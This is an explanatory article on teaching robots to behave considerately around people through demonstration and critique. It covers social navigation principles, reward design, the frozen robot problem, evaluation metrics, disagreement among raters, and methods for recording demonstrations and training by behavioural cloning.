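# Teaching robots to behave appropriately around people through demonstration and critique

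## What it means to teach a robot to behave well near people

Teaching a robot by demonstration and critique means showing it how to act, or judging how it has acted, instead of programming the behaviour. The method suits robots that share floors, pavements and workrooms with people, because most of us can tell considerate movement from rude movement when we see it but have trouble explaining the difference. Researchers call one large part of the problem social navigation, which means moving among people safely and in a way they find acceptable. Similar questions come up for robot arms working beside a person, for humanoids, and for military ground vehicles travelling with soldiers.

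Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel to a room at the far end of a hospital corridor. Halfway along, a dozen people queuing at a coffee counter block the corridor from wall to wall. The robot only needs to get past them. A porter with a trolley would slow down, catch someone's eye and perhaps murmur something, and two people would shuffle apart.

A robot near people must not hurt anyone, must not frighten people or get in their way, and should follow local custom. It can meet one of these demands while failing another. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) similarly list safety, comfort and compliance with social norms as separate principles, among eight in total. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that those around it are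 no worse off for its presence.

A robot that drives through a queue without touching anyone has met the safety requirement, but it may still scare a person whose heels it misses by a hand's width. A robot that stops two metres short of the queue hurts nobody, but it becomes a second obstruction in the corridor. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a real obstruction, in which several Coco delivery robots changed route simultaneously while leaving their station and bunched up on the pavement. The story mentions no injury, and the company apologised for the inconvenience.

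Custom is different again, because the right answer often depends only on habit. Francis and colleagues give the example of passing on the left or the right. Neither side is better in itself, but a robot that follows the local habit avoids many stand-offs. Circumstances also change how much custom matters. A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering post. People differ too, which makes it hard to settle on a single "correct" way to move around them, as Möller, Furnari and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation*.

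Personal space, the zone around a body that other people instinctively stay out of, seems the easiest part to turn into numbers. Francis and colleagues illustrate it with an "intimate" distance of 0.45 metres and a "personal" distance of 1.2 metres. In the corridor, a robot half a metre wide would need a gap of 2.9 metres to stay 1.2 metres from the person on either side. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, spaced people 0.5 to 1.5 metres apart in the artificial queues they generated to train a robot. So the robot cannot cross an ordinary queue without entering someone's personal space. Whether people mind presumably depends on how it crosses, for instance whether it slows down first and gives them time to move.

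### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is the information available to the robot at a given moment: where it is, where its goal lies, where the people are and how fast they are moving. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as driving at a certain speed while turning at a certain rate. The *policy* is the function that maps a state to an action, action = π(state), and the robot's computer evaluates it repeatedly as the scene changes. A *reward function* scores behaviour so that a training program can compare policies. A *cost function* is a reward function with the sign reversed.

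Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2025), in *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning*, write all of these out for a robot that has to join a queue. Their state holds the distance and angle from the robot to the goal, and the distance and angle to each person. There are four actions: forward, backward, turn left and turn right. Arriving earns a large reward, and every other step earns

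reward = (old distance to goal − new distance to goal) − k

where k is a small constant that makes dawdling expensive. The social part is a penalty. The researchers draw an invisible box around the queue, open only at its tail, and the robot loses points whenever it crosses the edge. They then train by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in simulation with the aim of collecting as much total reward as possible. An ordinary path planner sent the robot straight to the front of the line. With the learned social cost added, the same planner took it round to the back.

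Eirale and colleagues acknowledge their main assumption, that somebody already knows where the box should go. That box would be a mistake for the delivery robot because the robot's goal lies beyond the queue, and a heavy enough penalty for crossing the queue would keep it on the near side for as long as people were waiting. A reward function fits a particular errand in a particular place, and whoever writes it has to foresee both.

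### Demonstration and critique

Teaching lets people pass that judgement to a robot without having to write a formula. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, or driving the robot through it, for the robot to learn from. In the corridor, a nurse uses a joystick to steer the robot up to the line, waits until two people part and drives through, while a log pairs each state with the action she chose. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes the technique as deriving a policy from examples that match states to actions.

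A *critique* is any human judgement of behaviour the robot has already produced. In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens likewise uses timing to separate guidance, which comes before the robot acts, from feedback, which comes after.

The simplest critique is a score, or *evaluative feedback*. Someone in the queue presses "good" when the robot slows down and "bad" when it edges forward too soon. In a *preference comparison*, the same person watches one clip of the robot crossing near the counter and another of it crossing near the back of the queue, then picks the better one. A *correction* shows the robot a better action. A supervisor might pull the robot back half a metre, redraw its planned path on a tablet, or take the controls for the crossing and then hand them back (a *takeover*). *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes physical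 correction, in which a teacher watches the robot attempt a task and steps in to change its motion by hand. Methods that learn from such corrections assume that the corrected path is better than the original, which is false when an alarmed bystander shoves the robot into a wall.

These signals carry different amounts of information. A "bad" at the moment of crossing could mean the robot was too fast, too close or too late, and it has to try alternatives to find out which. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, notes more generally that evaluative feedback leaves more to the robot's exploration, while corrections and demonstrations give more information about what to do but require more human supervision. Exploration does little harm in simulation but is unwelcome in a hospital corridor. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and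 Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) treats the signals as complementary, with demonstrations giving the outline of a task, corrections the fine detail of the motion, and preferences a ranking of alternatives.

Critique also works when nobody can demonstrate the behavior. Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, compares this to basketball, where a fan who could never sink a three-pointer can still tell a good shot from a bad one. Similarly, many people who could not steer a robot through a crowd with a joystick would know at once if it cut them off.

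### Where fixed rules run out

Researchers have written some rules for how robots should behave near people, and a good enough set would make teaching unnecessary. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) suggests a rule for queues: fit a straight line through the people, find the point just behind the last person, allowing for personal space, and send the robot there. This rule is sensible for a robot fetching coffee but wrong for the delivery robot, even though the people, the walls and the queue are the same.

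A rule-writer can add a separate rule for crossing, but other situations need their own rules too. Eirale and colleagues mention an earlier hand-built method that brought a robot to the back of a line but couldn't move it up as the line advanced. Groups in conversation need another rule, since walking between two people who are talking is rude even when both stand still. The robot also has to recognise which rule applies, and a queue can look a lot like a row of people waiting for a lift. The rule-writer can't simply ask people what the norms are because, as Francis and colleagues note, people often never put them into words.

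Most of these hand-built systems are *geometric planners*, programs that search for a collision-free path on a map. Engineers can make them keep farther from people by raising the penalty for passing close, and they spend a lot of time tuning those penalties. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* that in some social situations no amount of tuning will make such a planner both safe and efficient.

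### The frozen robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the freezing robot problem, also called the frozen robot problem. Once a crowded environment passes a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe and the robot stops. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Role Playing Learning for Socially Concomitant Mobile Robot Navigation*, give the example of a narrow corridor, where a robot facing a crowd gets stuck if it cannot predict how people will jointly avoid collisions.

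Better prediction of where people will be in a few seconds helps a robot find a path through a thin crowd, but Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that prediction cannot be the full answer. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected total of length and collision penalties. Suppose prediction were perfect, so that each person's future path was a known line across the floor. As more people arrived, their lines would fill more of the floor, and the lowest total available would rise until no acceptable path was left. Uncertainty makes this worse because the planner must allow more room for each person. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain each person's position becomes, and soon the regions where somebody *might* be cover the whole floor.

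The problem is that the planner treats people's paths as fixed whatever the robot does. Real pedestrians make way for each other. A planner that ignores this will send a robot on a long detour around a few people walking side by side who would gladly have moved apart. The coffee queue shows the problem even more clearly, because people there are standing still and there is hardly any movement to predict. The robot has no path until someone steps aside, which people won't do until its approach gives them a reason to. Waiting may not help if new people keep joining the queue.

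Trautman's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together, each adjusting to the others. He rejected the assumption that people will always give way, which he thought would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He tested several planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people driving the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing includes excessive evasion as well as standing still, and in one run the robot veered so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

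Trautman designed his model of cooperation by hand and fitted it to data on how pedestrians move, without teaching the robot by critique. The frozen robot problem is therefore a strong reason to account for people's reactions, but a weaker reason to prefer any particular way of learning them.

Recent results support this, since learned policies often replace freezing with another problem. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) simulated a space three metres square with 11 to 21 people in it. ORCA, a standard rule-based method in which each party does half the work of avoiding the other, reached its goal without a collision in 95.2% of runs in the thinnest crowd and 74.8% in the densest. It froze more as the crowd thickened, even though it knew everyone's exact position and speed. Two earlier learned methods succeeded in less than half of runs in the thinnest crowd and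 about a tenth in the densest. The paper's own learned policy fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%.

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot that almost never stalled, running out of time in fewer than 0.5% of simulated runs. But it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of runs with five people in the room and 17.4% with ten. The researchers chose a reward function that subtracts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, so it is not very surprising that the robot keeps moving and sometimes hits people. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, reduced freezing in tests on recorded and simulated crowds by having the robot follow groups of people already heading its way. That should help in a busy station, but less around a queue that isn't moving.

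### The case for rules

Despite these faults, rules are much easier to test and fix than learned policies. If a geometric planner stops in front of a queue, an engineer can open the map, see which cost blocked the path, change it and rerun the old tests. If a learned policy drives the robot at somebody, the engineer has no such value to look up, and retraining may change the robot's behaviour in places where it was fine. Raj and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, most service robots deployed in the real world still used geometric systems, because companies could test them rigorously, deploy them with confidence and debug them easily. Such planners also perform better than their reputation suggests, matching the paths of human drivers in up to 80% of the scenes that Raj and colleagues examined.

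The argument for rules is strongest for preventing injury, since what counts as a collision is the same everywhere, and weakest for customs, which vary. This suggests using rules for safety and learning for customs, as some designs already do. Eirale and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to an existing planner and train a network only to mark places where it would be rude for a robot to go.

### Where the approach came from

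Learning from demonstration was already an established field when Argall and colleagues published their 2009 survey. Two years earlier, Brenna Argall had published a method that paired demonstrations with a teacher's critique. Robots were learning from human reactions even before that. Broekens cites a museum tour-guide robot from 1999 that adjusted its behaviour using only the number of visitors around it. In later work on trainable agents, people gave feedback deliberately, shaping a program's behaviour by approving or disapproving as it acted.

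The US Army Research Laboratory took up this approach with the University of Texas at Austin. In February 2018 it announced Deep TAMER, which learned to play an Atari game from critique. Conant, writing for the laboratory, reported that the researchers' much broader goal was machines that could learn quickly and safely from human teammates through demonstration, natural language instruction and critique. The researchers expected that soldiers and robots would encounter places neither had trained for, and that the soldiers would need a fast way to teach the robots what they had worked out.

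A team teaching the delivery robot to cross its queue would follow roughly these steps. It would decide which behaviour to teach and how to measure it, then record demonstrations and train a policy to copy them. Copying doesn't show why the demonstrators acted as they did, so the team would next work out what they were trading off, such as a longer wait against a closer pass. People would then score and compare the robot's own attempts and correct it while it works, and the team would combine these signals, which may conflict. Engineers would separately add limits that should hold whatever the robot has learned, such as a top speed near people. Finally, the team would test the robot with people who had no part in building it and decide whether to use it in other corridors.

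## Decide what to teach and how to measure it

The team with the delivery robot needs a way to tell a good crossing from a bad one before it trains anything. The full list of eight principles from Francis and colleagues, whose guidelines came out as a journal article in 2025, is a starting point:

- Safety: do not injure people, or damage their surroundings or other robots.
- Comfort: do not annoy people or cause them stress.
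- Legibility: move so that others can tell where the robot is going.
- Politeness: be considerate, both in movement (not cutting people off) and in signals (saying "excuse me").
- Social competency: follow the local norms for sharing space, such as taking turns.
- Understanding other agents: predict what people are about to do and make room for it.
- Proactivity: take the initiative to prevent or end a stand-off, for instance by inviting someone to enter a lift first.
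- Contextual appropriateness: suit the behaviour to the place, the task and the people.

The first seven principles are goals to pursue alongside the errand, and the eighth sets how much weight each gets. For example, a delivery robot should arguably keep farther from people than a guide robot, and people accept less room than usual in a small lift. The principles can also conflict. At the coffee queue, waiting might be more polite, but edging forward with an "excuse me" would be more proactive. Francis and colleagues give no formula for settling such conflicts and regard how best to weight several measures as an open problem.

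Francis and colleagues cite surveys that found close to a hundred measures in use, but researchers mostly report the basic ones. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of work that uses deep reinforcement learning, found that 65% of papers reported a success rate and 57% a collision rate. Only 30% reported the distance the robot kept from people, and 27% a measure of comfort or intrusion.

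### What the common measures leave out

Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the robot and any person during a run. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't reflect the robot's speed or how long it stays close, so briefly passing someone can score the same as staying beside them for a minute.

A robot that keeps a larger gap from people can behave worse. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran a small wheeled robot 320 times in a laboratory with eight different navigation programs, and 30 people who had walked around it rated it out of five. In one scenario, the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as somebody came out. The two programs that kept the largest average gaps, 0.83 and 0.60 metres, got the lowest overall ratings, 2.38 and 2.44. The highest-rated program kept 0.50 metres and got 3.85. Each of the two lowest-rated programs reached the goal in only one of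 five attempts, and the one with the largest gap kept stopping mid-turn as the person appeared. Each program had only five runs in this scenario, and the researchers treat most of their comparisons as tendencies.

Distance appeared more useful in an earlier study from the same laboratory. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people overhead animations of 24 robot runs and compared their ratings with eleven computed measures. Distance to the nearest person and time spent in the intimate zone were among the measures that best matched the ratings. Path length matched them poorly, and no measure captured smoothness well. The two studies' results may differ because animations show distances clearly but little else, and no robot is approaching the viewers.

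The 2025 study also sorted the runs into two groups, once by people's ratings and once by the computed measures. With all eleven measures, the two sortings matched no better than chance. The best subset of measures scored 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match, but it was picked from 2,047 combinations tried on 24 runs, so some of its success is probably luck.

Time to collision, which is meant to account for speed, is the number of seconds until the robot would hit someone if everybody kept moving in a straight line at their present speed. A robot driving at 0.6 metres per second towards a stationary person 1.2 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds, even if it is about to brake. A robot passing ten centimetres from the shoulders of a row of people is not on a collision course, so this measure would give no warning.

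All of these figures depend on which runs the researchers count. A run that ends in a crash is often short, which distorts minimum distance and time to collision. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore computes social measures only over runs in which the robot reached its goal. That is reasonable as long as the success rate appears next to them, because a robot that crashes in every difficult scene would be scored only on the easy ones. *RESONATE* counts all runs, so its figures are not directly comparable.

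The same metric name can also mean opposite things in different papers. Francis and colleagues define "space compliance" as the share of a run in which someone is closer than a set distance, so lower is better. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) define it as the share of time in which nobody is that close, so higher is better.

Vaglio and colleagues also tried to measure yielding. They counted their robot as yielding if it slowed to 0.1 metres per second or less while somebody was within 1.5 metres in a 90-degree wedge ahead of it. By this definition, a robot that stood still in front of people would get a perfect score. In simulation, a standard geometric planner yielded 64.5% of the time and their own learned policy only 32.4%. But the planner ran out of time in 20.1% of runs, against 0.7% for the policy, and the researchers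 suggest that part of the planner's apparent yielding was freezing.

Questionnaires avoid some of these problems by asking the people concerned. Francis and colleagues consider them the most meaningful measure if researchers run them well. But questionnaires are slow and expensive, and a rating of two out of five gives an engineer little idea of what to change.

The answers also depend on who you ask. At the symposium behind the guidelines, participants reported that robot researchers forgave more errors than people new to robots, and that the staff who looked after robots all day forgave the most. Some described robots that had never collided with their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way.

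### Finding the behaviour that needs teaching

Path deviation is the distance between the robot's path and a reference path. If a person chose the reference path, the deviation reflects whatever that person was considering, including things nobody has written down. Raj and colleagues used this comparison to find where ordinary geometric planners already behave acceptably and where a robot needs teaching.

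They took their reference paths from SCAND, a set of recordings of four people driving two robots around a busy Texas campus. At each moment, they gave a planner the last two seconds of sensor data and a goal ten metres ahead on the driver's path, and had it compute a route. They called the route socially compliant if its distance *d* from the driver's path was below a small threshold.

To measure *d* they used the Hausdorff distance. Picture a wide hall from above, with the driver's path as a straight ten-metre line down the middle. The planner's path has the same two ends but bulges to the left, two metres out at its widest. From every point on the bulge, draw the shortest possible line to the driver's path, and keep the longest of these lines. Then do the same from the driver's path to the bulge. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results, here two metres. For a driver's path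 A and a planned path B:

d = max { max over a in A of (min over b in B of |a − b|), max over b in B of (min over a in A of |a − b|) }

Measuring in both directions detects a planned path that ends too early. Suppose the planner's path follows the driver's exactly but ends after four metres. Every point on it lies on the driver's path, so measuring from the planner's path to the driver's gives zero. But the far end of the driver's path is six metres from the nearest planned point, so *d* is six metres.

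Raj and colleagues tested four geometric planners. The best was move_base, a standard open-source program and the only one of the four with no social rules. It achieved the 80% match with human drivers, where a path counted as a match if it was less than one metre from the driver's. In roughly 5% of scenes, the planners' paths were more than three metres from the driver's. The researchers looked closely at 50 of these scenes and found that many required reasoning about people that a geometric planner cannot do. One example is the delivery robot's problem, a line of people in the way.

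This suggests an easy way to decide what to teach. The hospital team could record people driving the robot on its rounds, replay the recordings through the existing planner and look at the scenes where the planner's path differs most from the driver's. Scenes where the paths barely differ, such as an empty corridor, probably need no teaching.

The researchers then trained a policy by behavioural cloning, which means copying the action a demonstrator took in the same situation. The policy beat move_base on SCAND scenes held back from training. It did much worse on new scenes that the team staged in a laboratory, while move_base did as well as before. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. *RESONATE* reports a similar problem. Trepella and colleagues had meant to include policies trained by reinforcement learning, but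 most of those trained with social costs did too badly on the real robot.

Since the two methods failed in different scenes, Raj and colleagues built a hybrid. They labelled every training scene by whether the geometric planner, move_base, had stayed within the threshold, and trained a classifier to predict that label from the scene. They trained the cloned policy only on the scenes where move_base had strayed. In use, the hybrid runs move_base when the classifier predicts it will stay within the threshold, and the cloned policy otherwise. On both sets of recordings, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods.

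On real robots, the researchers had to take a vote over the classifier's recent decisions so that the robot wouldn't keep switching between planners. They also had to force a switch to the geometric planner whenever an obstacle came too close. They tuned these settings separately for each robot and location.

They then tested a wheeled Jackal at George Mason University and a four-legged Spot at the University of Texas at Austin. The robot met a person head-on, at an intersection or at a narrow doorway. Ten people took part in each scenario, with five encounters per method, and rated statements such as "The robot moved to avoid me". The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

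| Robot and scenario | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | **4.04** |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | **4.06** |
| Jackal, doorway | **4.08** | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | **3.73** | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | **3.48** |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | **3.82** |

The hybrid did best in four of six cases. It lost to move_base at the Jackal's doorway and, by a negligible 0.03, in Spot's head-on meeting. Its win at the Jackal's intersection is also too small to mean much, because the classifier mostly selected move_base there and at the doorway. Its gains were clear in the other three cases. The cloned policy alone was often unsafe on the Jackal, and the researchers had to intervene in some runs to prevent a collision.

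The same planner, move_base, scored 3.98 at the Jackal's intersection and 2.72 at Spot's. Raj and colleagues suggest that people expect a legged robot to sidestep as a person would, which move_base could not make Spot do. The campuses and participants also differed, so the robot's body may not fully explain the difference. Still, a team would be unwise to assume that one robot's ratings apply to another.

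### When the demonstrator's path is not the only good one

The 80% and 5% figures rest on the assumption that the driver's path is the right one. Raj and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may not be the only compliant behaviour. Some of the planners' failures could therefore be harmless alternatives. Suppose the driver passes a standing person 0.8 metres to the left, and the planner's path passes 0.8 metres to the right. The paths are 1.6 metres apart, so the planner fails the one-metre test, although the person may not care which side the robot takes.

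The test is also too lenient near people. With a one-metre threshold, a path that left somebody only 0.3 metres of room could pass even if the driver had left 1.2 metres. And the Hausdorff distance ignores time, since it compares only lines on the floor. A robot that drove through the coffee queue at full speed would match a driver who stopped, waited for a gap and drove through slowly, as long as both followed the same line. The measure therefore cannot detect waiting or slowing down, which are much of what the hospital team wants to teach.

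So the 80% is best read as the share of scenes where the planner chose roughly the same route as a person, which is a weaker claim than saying it behaved well. The ratings from the physical tests are better evidence about behaviour, because those participants judged what the robot did without comparing it to a recorded path. A team could improve the replay test by recording several drivers in the same scene, measuring the distance from the planner's path to the nearest of theirs, and comparing speeds. The recordings would also show how much the drivers differ.

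### People disagree about what is appropriate

Most systems that learn from ratings average them, which hides disagreement. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, borrowed a method from film recommendation to predict each person's judgement separately. The system learns a short list of numbers for each person (p), each scene (q) and each robot action (r), and in its basic form it predicts a score as

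score = Σ pₖqₖrₖ + person's offset + scene's offset + overall offset

Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but one of them might end up reflecting how much a person minds a robot carrying hot food near children. The person's offset accounts for some people rating everything highly. The full system also uses information about what is in the scene, which helps when it has few ratings.

The researchers tested this on two sets of ratings. In the first, 444 people had judged household actions, such as vacuuming or starting a conversation, in simulated living rooms. The best model that used only the scene had a correlation of 0.31 with individual ratings, and adding the personal part raised this to 0.57. In the second set, 12 people had judged robot navigation, and the correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.94.

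People may mostly agree about how a robot should move and disagree about what it should do in their homes, but the twelve raters could easily have been like-minded. Part of the gain in the living rooms may come from the personal offsets, which improve the predicted scores without changing which action a person likes best.

For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 short descriptions of situations at home with a companion robot and drew the possible responses from a list of 18 behaviours. A hundred people each judged about 40 scenarios, in Chinese, marking which responses were appropriate, which were inappropriate and which was their first choice. On average, the most popular first choice in a scenario got 51.5% of the votes.

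People can disagree about the best action while broadly agreeing about which actions are acceptable. In one scenario, the robot's battery is low and it has a job to do in 25 minutes. Fourteen of 17 people thought it appropriate for the robot to charge, and 11 of the 16 valid first choices were for charging. Twelve people thought it appropriate for the robot to quietly keep someone company, but only one ranked that first. Asking only whether each action was appropriate would have made quiet company look nearly as popular as charging.

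People were not very consistent with themselves either. Each participant saw one scenario twice, and of the 99 with usable answers, only 43 made the same first choice both times. Xu and colleagues point out that a single repeat can't separate inattention from a real change of mind. Still, the low agreement suggests that some of the apparent differences between people are noise, which personalisation can't predict.

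Language models could help a team short of volunteers weed out bad ideas, but they are a poor way to find out what a minority of people would want. Xu and colleagues gave the same scenarios to seven models, each under 16 different personalities, and compared equal numbers of answers from people and models. People's first choices included an average of 4.68 different actions per scenario, while the models' included between 2.06 and 3.46. When the 16 personalities of one model, GPT-5.6-sol, voted on an action, the winning action matched a given person's first choice 41.0% of the time and was one that person had marked inappropriate 11.7% of the time. The personalities were not a sample of any real population, so different prompts might produce more variety.

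### One standard, or one for each user

A single standard is hard to avoid in the hospital corridor, because the robot meets a dozen strangers at once and can cross their queue in only one way. It also has no ratings from them, and a system like *StARS* needs some from a person before it can tell that person's taste from anyone else's. The sensible target is a crossing that very few people would call unacceptable, even if few would call it their favourite. The team should look at the spread of the ratings as well as the average, because an average of three out of five could mean that everyone was lukewarm or that half the queue was frightened.

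A robot in someone's home sees the same few people every day and has time to learn from them. Ozbey and colleagues found that the first ratings improved predictions the most, with smaller gains after that. They haven't yet tried the system on a physical robot.

Adjusting to culture looks like a compromise between these two. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026) argues that social rules are not universal and that designers should allow for cultural differences. This works well for conventions such as which side to pass on, which a team can set once per site, but less well for matters of taste. *Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of social judgements that did not involve robots, found that people agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. The study links this to earlier research showing that people notice more variety within their own group and judge unfamiliar cultures by simpler patterns. If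 that is right, local people will give a designer a less consistent but more accurate picture of local manners than outsiders will.

The wording of the question also matters. In the same study, participants in Brazil and India left more room for personal preference when choosing for themselves than when judging what was socially appropriate, while participants in the United States and South Africa left less. The same person may therefore answer "Would you mind if the robot passed here?" and "Is it rude for the robot to pass here?" differently. The first question suits a robot learning one user's preferences, and the second suits one that needs a rule for strangers.

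## Record demonstrations and train the robot to copy them

Once the hospital team has chosen which scenes to teach, it needs demonstrations of how to handle them. A person can drive the robot by remote control, guide its arm by hand, or walk the route wearing sensors. The team can also extract people's movements from existing video. These methods differ in cost, in how natural the recorded scenes are, and in how well the recorded movements suit the robot's body.

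### Driving the robot by remote control

SCAND, the campus recordings that Raj and colleagues replayed through their planners, is an example of demonstration by remote control. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes how the four drivers, two of them co-authors, steered a Jackal and a Spot with a joystick. They collected 8.7 hours of driving, covering 25 miles in 138 trajectories. The robots logged the joystick commands along with camera images, laser scans and their own motion.

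The drivers recorded unstaged scenes among whoever happened to be out at peak hours. According to UT Austin's project page, *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, the recordings come from 15 days, including two football game days. The drivers averaged about 35 minutes a day, and driving required a robot and a person's full attention the whole time.

The body mismatch is small, because the robot itself carried out the recorded commands. But the driver and the robot perceived different things. The driver walked about two metres behind, and could notice a glance or hear a group coming round a corner when the robot's sensors might not. A policy cannot copy a decision that depended on information it never receives. The driver may also have changed how people behaved, since they might step aside more readily for a robot with somebody walking behind it than for one on its own.

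The drivers also had different styles. Karnan and colleagues took 16 trajectories that two of the drivers had recorded on the same road and trained a classifier to tell from ten seconds of data who was driving. It was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that there is more than one socially compliant way to drive the same route. But the classifier's input included the joystick signal, so it may have told the drivers apart by how they handle a joystick as well as by how they treat pedestrians.

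Hours of driving are a poor measure of how many situations a dataset covers. Karnan and colleagues tagged each trajectory in SCAND with the kinds of encounter it contained, and found 74 cases of moving with the flow of people but only six of crossing a stationary queue, which is the hospital team's problem. *Legs Over Arms* (2026) also describes the dataset's interaction with people as relatively sparse. All the data comes from one American city, where people tend to keep right and overtake on the left, so a policy trained on it may do the same elsewhere.

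### Guiding an arm by hand

To teach a robot arm by hand, a person switches it into a mode in which the motors only cancel the arm's weight, then moves it through the task. The arm can always repeat these positions because it has just been in them.

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tabletop tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick and gesturing in the air, then replayed all 168 demonstrations. Demonstrations of wrapping a cable averaged 24 seconds by hand, 65 with the joystick and 75 with gestures. The replays succeeded 58.1%, 53.1% and 48.8% of the time, respectively. The joystick did best on the easiest task, dropping a peg into a bowl, with a 99.2% success rate compared with 88.0% for hand guidance. Guided demonstrations were also faster for a robot hand in *KineDex* (2025), taking about half as long as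 remote-controlled ones for pressing a syringe and less than a third as long for picking up a bottle.

Hand guidance can also produce better policies. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks, using the same demonstrator throughout. Hand-guided data gave the best results for opening a drawer and flipping a glass. It did worse on pressing a sanitiser pump, because the recording captured the arm's positions but not the force applied.

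Hand guidance takes extra work because the demonstrator's hands get in the way of the cameras, so the team has to replay each motion without the person to get clean images. Most people in Li and colleagues' user study preferred hand guidance for controlling the robot but would choose remote control for collecting data on a large scale. As a compromise, the researchers mixed a few hand-guided demonstrations with many remote-controlled ones, and the mix did about 20% better on average than either kind alone.

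Replaying a motion works for a drawer because the drawer will be in the same place the second time. If the arm is handing somebody a cup, that person may not reach out in the same way again. Hand guidance also requires the teacher to stand within reach of the arm, and Vanc and colleagues list safe physical access as a requirement. None of these experiments involved a bystander, so we can learn from them how to record an arm's motion but very little about how to make it considerate.

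### Wearing sensors and mining video

With wearable sensors, people can record demonstrations without a robot. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) introduced the MuSoHu dataset, for which seven people walked to set destinations in public places wearing a sensor helmet and carrying a laptop. They could record almost anywhere, and the people around them behaved naturally, though they were reacting to a person in an odd helmet rather than a robot.

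The body mismatch is much larger. A person can turn sideways to slip through a gap that a robot half a metre wide cannot enter. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) points out that human recordings also contain no information about the robot's joints and motors, and no actions a robot could execute directly. Somebody has to convert the human movement into robot commands first. Humanoids match the human body more closely but still need this step. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) trained a humanoid on human and robot demonstrations together, after converting the camera views and actions of both to a common form.

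Large models increasingly rely on such data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) contrasts π0, which used about 10,000 hours of remote-controlled robot data, with the more recent GR00T N1.7, which used 20,000 hours of first-person human video.

Existing video takes even less work to collect. For *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) downloaded 44 walking-tour videos from 29 cities. Their software estimated the camera's path, the ground that was safe to walk on, and each pedestrian's position and speed. This produced 33.8 hours of usable training footage, nearly four times as much as SCAND. Processing took 4.5 minutes per 20-second clip, or about 19 days on a single processor for the clips they kept.

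The same researchers tested how well human paths suit a robot by moving a simulated one, 0.7 metres by 0.5, along the path of the person holding the camera. It avoided collisions in only 72% of clips and hit a pedestrian in 21%. The collisions presumably come partly from errors in estimating distances from one camera and partly from people fitting through gaps too narrow for a robot.

### What good demonstrators leave out

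Good drivers anticipate and avoid trouble, so recordings of good driving contain few near-misses or emergency stops. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes stopping as nearly absent from SCAND's demonstrations. SCAND's robots did wait for people to open doors, but a planned wait is very different from braking because a child has run out.

This leaves the policy with the least information about the moments that matter most. A team can't easily record those moments with real people, since the nurse would have to drive the robot at somebody and brake late. But it could safely record some recoveries, for instance by starting the robot at a bad angle to the wall of an empty corridor and having her steer it back.

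### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning, the copying method that Raj and colleagues used, needs a measure of how wrong the policy is. Researchers call this measure the loss, and a common choice is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's:

loss(θ) = (1/N) Σ |π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ|²

Here sᵢ is a recorded state, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took in that state, and N is the number of recorded pairs. θ is the set of numbers inside the network that training gradually adjusts to reduce the loss. If the nurse drove at 0.4 metres per second and the policy outputs 0.6, that pair contributes 0.2² = 0.04.

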